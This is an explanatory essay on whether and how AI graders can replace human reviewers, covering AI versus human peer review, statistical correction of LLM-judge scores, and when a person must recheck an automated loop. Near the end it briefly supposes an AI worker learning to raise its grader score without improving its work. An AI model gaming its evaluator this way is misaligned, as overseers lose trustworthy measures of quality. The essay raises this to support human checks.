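Models don't always perform worse than human reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews, judging whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

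GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The human reviewers were official reviewers for respected journals, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

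The study's design may have helped the AI reviewers somewhat. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they made 4.2 on average, compared with 8.8 in the human reviews. A reviewer who mentions only the most important problems can more easily keep the average quality high. The AI reviewers also had to support each criticism with quotations, which probably raised their ratings for evidence.

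The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of their errors came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material across long files, or exaggerating minor problems. Exaggerating minor problems resembles what happened to the two research papers, where serious faults got lost among small ones. The scientists also didn't ask either side to decide whether work should pass, which is a different task from picking good criticisms.

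The AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its 2026 review process and surveyed authors and committee members afterwards. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Still, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Authors were nearly evenly divided over whether the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers had missed. The survey recorded opinions and did not check what each reviewer found.

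### How closely people review

Studies that compare people with automated graders often give the people unusually good conditions. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and gave them a bonus if their peers thought highly of their reviews. The authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions. Most reviewers have less time and more to read, and they get tired.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer had roughly doubled by April 2026.

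The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The pull requests also got longer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
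| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. With twice the load and the same amount of written feedback, reviewers probably read at least some of the code less closely, though a reviewer can also read good code carefully and have nothing to say about it.

The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lost human reviews may not have been finding much, or they may have been finding problems that take longer to appear or that make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The available measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

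Careful human review can fail as well. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The later audit still found about 82 problems with serious faults. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human solutions, which other maintainers of the same projects had once judged good enough to merge. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters, but a team that replaces its grader with one hurried person may get worse verdicts at greater cost.

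The email company's realistic alternative to an automated loop may be an editor who opens eighty drafts on a Friday afternoon and approves most of them after reading the first line. An automated grader could well do better than that, so the case for keeping her has to rest on what she does when she has time to read properly.

### What a team loses when nobody reads the work

An editor who reads properly contributes several things, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

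| What a person contributes | Example from the email company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that nobody stated | The company never uses customers' first names | Measured for code |
| Noticing what no criterion covers | A draft contains another customer's order number | Partly measured |
| Knowledge of the real user | This customer has already complained twice | Mostly argued |
| Informative disagreement | Two editors disagree about a condolence note because the guidance is unclear | Partly measured |
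| A person answerable for the verdict | The editor has to explain why a bad version went out | Argued |
| Understanding gained from reading | The editor knows what kinds of request the assistant handles badly | Mostly argued |

The evidence is strongest for unstated requirements, because maintainers rejected so much working code for ignoring their projects' conventions. Some missed requirements were stated, though. In the 2025 study, METR told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, but three of the four passing attempts still had formatting or type errors, which the tests didn't check for. The team can add a criterion for either kind of problem only after a person has found it, but automated graders should miss fewer of these problems over time.

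The SWE-bench Pro audit provides some evidence that human reviewers may be better at noticing what tests leave out. The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most over tests that checked too little and could let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. To spot such a gap, a reviewer has to think of something the tests should have covered. But both groups could assign several labels to one task, and OpenAI reports that they sometimes disagreed about categories, so part of the difference may be in labelling. The investigator agents also found many such gaps, so the ability isn't uniquely human.

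The effect of knowing the users is harder to isolate. One task in the 2025 study was to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version skipped any gaps in the list and returned the list afterwards, while the human version did neither. No test covered these differences. The METR researcher who read the code noticed them but couldn't tell which behaviour was right. The maintainers would have been better able to judge, because they know how people use the library. This example suggests that skill at reading code isn't enough, but none of these studies estimates how much knowing the users helps, because none compares reviewers who know them with equally skilled reviewers who don't.

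A single grader's score hides disagreement that a team could learn from. If two editors reach opposite verdicts on a condolence note, one of them may be careless, or the company may never have decided how formal such notes should be. OpenAI used disagreement in this way when it sent disputed tasks for further investigation. Human reviewers also repeated each other less in the study by Kim and colleagues, where pairs of them overlapped in 3% of their criticisms, compared with 21% for pairs of AI reviewers. Models tend to share mistakes, and in this study they also shared useful observations. Replacing three human reviewers with three models might therefore improve the average comment while reducing the number of different problems found. Nobody has measured how often the extra variety leads to a better final decision.

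The argument for making a person accountable is that someone who will have to explain a bad release has a reason to look carefully, and her colleagues can question her and hold her to a promise. A model can write an explanation, but it has no job or reputation at stake. None of these studies tests whether accountability improves verdicts. Even METR's maintainers were making hypothetical decisions about code they would never have to maintain. The silent approvals at the software company are a reason for caution, because each had a person's name on it too, and a person responsible for more work than she can read won't review it carefully.

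People also learn about a system by reading what it produces. Patwardhan and colleagues learned from the GDPval experts' explanations of their choices that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. The researchers added a general instruction to have the model turn its files into images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, and the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work rose by five percentage points, though the researchers had also changed other parts of the setup. An automated grader that looks at the pages could have found the squares too. The benefit here came from the experts' reasons, which the overall score didn't include.

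Reading an agent's records doesn't guarantee that reviewers can fix its failures. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records themselves and also had Claude Fable 5 use the records to improve the setup. The model made broad changes based on a single example. The researchers' own changes didn't fix the main failures either. For example, they told the agents to explore for longer, but the agents still settled on an approach too soon. The team did gain a clearer account of why the papers were poor, which helps in deciding whether to trust such an agent with the next project.

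Reviewers don't report everything they learn. Code review spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues as well as catching defects, and the rate of reversed changes doesn't measure whether that knowledge is still spreading. The email editor's criteria also change as she reads, so if she stops reading, she may keep approving a rubric that no longer describes what she wants.

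## Checking the loop against a small set of human judgements

The editor can check the grader by judging a random sample of the drafts herself. She can then estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct its score for the rest.

Suppose the assistant wrote 1,200 drafts last month and the grader marked each one pass or fail. The editor picks 200 with a random number generator. She shouldn't pick drafts that look interesting, or only those the grader failed, because the grader's error rate may differ on those. She should also leave out any she used to tune the grader's instructions, since the grader will probably do better on them.

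She then marks each draft without seeing the grader's verdict, so it can't sway her. If a colleague helps, the two of them mark separately and settle differences by a rule they agreed on beforehand.

The labels have to come from people. In the loop Wahi describes, people scored only 15 of the 54 reference items. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement was between one model and another. Wahi calls this a real weakness.

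The editor's results look like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor passes** | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| **Editor fails** | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The grader passes 133 of the 140 good drafts, a sensitivity of 0.95, and fails 36 of the 60 bad ones, a specificity of 0.60. It agrees with the human judgements on 84.5% of all the drafts, but it passes 40% of the bad ones.

### Correcting the pass rate

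The grader passed 800 of the 1,000 drafts that the editor didn't read, or 80%. Call this observed rate p, the true share of good drafts t, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The passes consist of good drafts that the grader rightly accepted and bad ones that it wrongly accepted:

p = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = t × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and so:

t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

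So about 727 of the 1,000 drafts are good. The grader passed about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 bad ones, which adds up to 800. Roughly one in seven of the drafts it approved is bad.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that an imperfect judge's raw score is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. For the editor's grader, the two kinds of error cancel out only when 89% of drafts are good. The raw score also understates progress. If the share of good drafts rose from 70% to 80%, the pass rate would rise by only 5.5 points.

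According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines skip this correction and either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes that don't model its errors.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The 73% depends on error rates that the editor estimated from a small sample. Only 60 of her drafts were bad, so the grader's true specificity could plausibly be from 0.48 to 0.72. The corrected rate would be 65% at the low end of that range and 78% at the high end.

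Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one formula, where n is the number of drafts that only the grader marked:

standard error of t = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(number of bad drafts labelled) + t² × Se(1 − Se)/(number of good drafts labelled) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

The standard error is about 0.046, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 82%. The method also includes small-sample adjustments, which hardly change this result. If the editor ignored the grader's mistakes, she would report 80%, with an interval of 78% to 82%. This narrower interval looks precise but excludes the best estimate of the true figure.

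Dividing by Se + Sp − 1, called Youden's J, magnifies every error, nearly doubling it when J is 0.55. Automatically grading more drafts helps little, because even a million would shrink the margin of error only from 9 points to about 8.

The editor would do better to ignore the grader and use only her own labels. She passed 140 of her 200 drafts, or 70%, which gives an interval of 64% to 76%. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on a different benchmark.

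### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction on the unlabelled items and subtract the average error on the labelled ones. The editor's grader passed 157 of the 200 labelled drafts and she passed 140, so it was too generous by 17/200, or 8.5 points:

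estimate = 80% − 8.5% = 71.5%

The researchers call this measure of the prediction error the rectifier. The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the error varies from one draft to the next, and the calculation does not divide by a small J. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also describes a weighted version, which averages this estimate with the one from human labels alone. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the human-only estimate. For the editor, the best weight on the first estimate is about 0.57.

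| Method | Estimated share of good drafts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw pass rate | 80% | 78–82% |
| Editor's 200 labels alone | 70% | 64–76% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 73% | 64–82% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.5% | 66–77% |
| Weighted version | 71% | 66–76% |

The advantage disappears if the labelled drafts are no longer typical. Suppose a new version of the skill raises the share of good drafts to 90%, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader will pass 89.5% of the new drafts. Subtracting the old 8.5 points gives the editor 81%, while the sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 90%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms that the formula still works when the share of good work changes, but also reports that another calibration method needs fewer labels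 when the share stays the same.

### Comparing two versions

The formula is robust only if the grader makes the same mistakes at the same rate for both versions of the skill. Suppose the old skill's bad drafts are mostly rude, and the grader catches 70% of them. The new skill's bad drafts mostly leave out the deadline, and the grader catches only 40%. For both versions, it passes 95% of the good drafts (a sensitivity of 0.95).

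| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good drafts | 80% | 75% |
| Grader's pass rate | 82% | 86% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.60 | 76% | 84% |
| Corrected with each version's own specificity | 80% | 75% |

The grader scores the worse version higher, and the shared correction makes the mistake look more convincing by nearly doubling the gap between the two pass rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the exact condition for such a reversal: the worse system's corrected score must be inflated relative to the better one's by more than the true gap between them. Here, the new version's score is about 9 points too high and the old one's is nearly 4 points too low, a difference of nearly 13 points, while the true gap is 5.

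In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using real data from exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In the harder of the two subjects he studied, using the same correction for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system. If the values clearly differ, a team shouldn't share the correction, and even a difference near zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

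A grader's error rates can vary even if it doesn't know which system it is grading. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. They didn't rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause. Still, these judges could give a lower score to an agent that takes more steps, even if it succeeds just as often.

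A judge can also penalise systems for being better than it is. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own. If a new system correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks that answer as a mistake. When every system is right wherever the judge is right, the best system gets the lowest score.

A model judge can agree with a human on which item is better but disagree on by how much. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge ranked code much as a human rater did, but the gap it reported was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. That comparison covers only one rater and 20 pairs, and the error may have been the rater's.

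A comparator needs human labels too. If it usually picks the longer of two drafts, we can't tell from its choices whether the longer drafts are better or the comparator is biased toward length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations, and suggests testing for the bias with a few trusted labels. Among fifteen judges, the bias toward length was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones.

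The safest approach is for the editor to label a random sample of perhaps 100 drafts from each version. Ameur and colleagues also recommend random human checks as the default. In 250 simulated comparisons of four agents, a correction shared across the agents never ranked all four correctly, and its largest bias was about 25 points. With random human checks, the largest bias was under 0.3 points. The data were partly synthetic, but random human checks don't depend on the grader's errors being stable.

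### When to repeat the check

The editor needs new labels whenever the grader's model, the rubric or the kind of task changes. A new worker or a rewritten skill can also change which faults appear, as in the drafts that were rude or left out the deadline. If the company adds complaint letters to an assistant that used to write only internal emails, the editor can learn little about the letters from the old error rates.

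She should decide how many drafts to label before she starts. If she recalculates the interval after each draft and stops as soon as the new version looks better, she will find too many false improvements. Ameur and colleagues simulated repeated checking with up to 3,000 items, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Their wider intervals remain valid however often someone checks, but only for an agent that doesn't change. If the loop rewrites the skill every round, each version needs its own estimate.

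### The alternative annotator test

A team may instead want to know whether the grader could replace one of its human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a test for this that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three editors and the AI grader all mark 100 drafts. The test compares how well the first editor and the grader each match the other two editors. If the other two editors and the grader pass a draft but the first editor fails it, the grader wins that draft. A tie counts as a win for both. The grader and the first editor are each scored by the share of drafts they win.

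A significance test then checks whether the grader's score is higher than the editor's score minus an allowance, which the team chooses to reflect the extra cost of human work. The team repeats this with each editor left out in turn and corrects for running several tests. If the grader passes against at least half the editors, the team can justify using it in place of a person. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the ten, at least one model met this standard with some version of the prompt.

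The standard test can pass a useless grader when bad work is rare. Suppose five of the 100 drafts are bad, the three editors always agree, and the grader marks every draft as good. It ties with each editor on 95 drafts and loses on five, so it scores 95% and each editor scores 100%. With an allowance of ten points, the grader's five-point deficit is significantly smaller than the allowance against every editor (p is about 0.012). The grader therefore counts as beating all three editors, even though it caught none of the bad drafts. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, which the email company would need. They also propose a version that compares the grader with a single expert, which would suit a company with only one editor.

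*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and tests whether agreement within the panel falls too far. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases tried, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. Passing the test doesn't correct the grader's scores, so a team that wants a reliable pass rate also needs the earlier methods.

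### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human labelling a grader can save. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, then even with unlimited automated grading:

value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a grader

For the editor's grader, ρ is about 0.61, so combining its marks with her 200 labels gives an estimate at most as precise as about 320 labels would give alone. With the 1,000 drafts the grader has marked, the estimate is as precise as one from about 290 labels.

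The main result applies when the grader's accuracy is no higher than the share of the system's work that is good. ρ² then can't exceed one half, so the grader can at best make each human label worth two labels used alone. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are good and the grader is right on 90. If it catches all ten bad drafts but also rejects ten good ones, each human label is worth 1.8. If it passes every draft, it is still right on 90 but adds no information, so each label is worth only one. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels will be needed.

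The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a uniform random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of each item. It also assumes that judging the work is about as hard as doing it. This last assumption matters most for the email company, because checking whether a draft includes the deadline is much easier than writing a tactful refusal. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system could raise the limit from two to four. Careful sampling within groups of similar items may also help a little.

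In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the value stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The experiments used 2024 models, but the limit still applies to newer graders if the systems they grade have improved as much. The editor's grader doesn't meet the condition for the limit, since it is right on 84.5% of drafts and only 70% are good, but its value is still below two.

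### Where a person's time does most

If a grader can at best double the value of a human label, the editor's time is still scarce, and she should probably start by reading the data. Husain and Shankar (2026), who say they have helped more than 50 companies with evaluation, complain in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that evaluation tools push teams towards generic metrics and full automation before they have looked at their data. Their tools help a person sample an agent's records and sort the failures before writing a judge. A separate tool then checks the judge against human labels and uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct for bias.

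She should approve the rubric next, because the judges in RubricBench did much better with human criteria than with their own. After that, she should spend most of her time on the random sample. At two minutes each, 200 drafts take nearly seven hours.

Drafts on which graders disagree are worth reading too, but she shouldn't read only those, because graders can agree on a wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases where a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. The middle verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

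If she reads every disputed draft and one in ten of the others, she has to count each of the others ten times when she estimates the overall pass rate. Otherwise the disputed drafts will have too much influence. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the best possible choice of items to label would have reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 7% compared with uniform random sampling. The main reason to read disputed drafts is therefore to learn from them.

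She can also mix unmarked known-bad outputs, such as the damaged drafts she used to test the rubric, in with the ordinary ones. The team records whether the grader catches them, and makes sure they don't count toward the scores or reach customers. Even if the grader catches all 20 planted faults, it could still be missing up to 14% of such faults. Planted drafts can also test human reviewers, which would help a company whose staff approve most work without comment.

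Planted faults shouldn't go into the correction formula, though, because they may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader caught 90% of the planted faults but only 60% of the natural ones, using the 90% figure would give a corrected rate of 82% instead of 73%, which is worse than making no correction.

A person who has read some of the failures should still decide whether to ship, because the corrected rate doesn't show how serious those failures are.

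#### Salesforce's loop

*Closing the Loop* (Sechdeva) describes how Salesforce uses the comments reviewers already write to improve a skill its engineers built to write other skills. Reviewers kept making the same comments on the results, so a weekly program now collects the comments, groups the repeated ones and edits the skill-writing skill's instructions. The program runs only if the team has merged at least 15 new skills, so that one reviewer's taste doesn't dominate. It makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines per cycle, stops if any automated check gets worse, and submits the result for human review.

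The program changed the instructions in only two of the first six cycles. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the instructions were stabilizing, and measures success by the drop in repeated comments. But comments also drop when reviewers are too busy to write them. He acknowledges that the method fails if people approve work without reading it.

Before the seventh cycle, the company changed its rules for the information at the top of each skill file. Reviewers flagged the outdated guidance in five pull requests, and the system corrected it. The system detected the problem through those flags, although Sechdeva writes that no one else noticed it.

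Salesforce still requires a person to review new skills, and hopes to make that optional once its automated reviewer is reliable enough. If human review becomes optional, the program will lose the human comments it depends on. Salesforce could keep some by sending a random sample of new skills to people even after the rest merge automatically.

### Signs that the loop needs a person now

Some warning signs call for a check before the next scheduled sample. One is that almost no drafts fail. The editor's grader rejects 5% of good drafts, so even if every draft were good, only about 95% should pass. If the pass rate reaches 98%, the formula estimates that 105% of drafts are good, which is impossible. Over a large number of drafts, chance can't explain that, so the grader's error rates must have changed.

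If the pass rate rises from 80% to 90% but customers still report missing deadlines as often per hundred emails, the worker may have learned to raise its score without improving its work. The complaints could also be about something the rubric leaves out. Reading twenty of the emails that led to complaints would probably show which.

The team should also bring the editor back when the grader misses a planted fault, especially one it used to catch, when disagreement between graders suddenly rises, or when a kind of request appears that wasn't in the labelled sample. If the missed fault could do serious harm, such as revealing another customer's address, the team should stop sending drafts automatically until she has read some.
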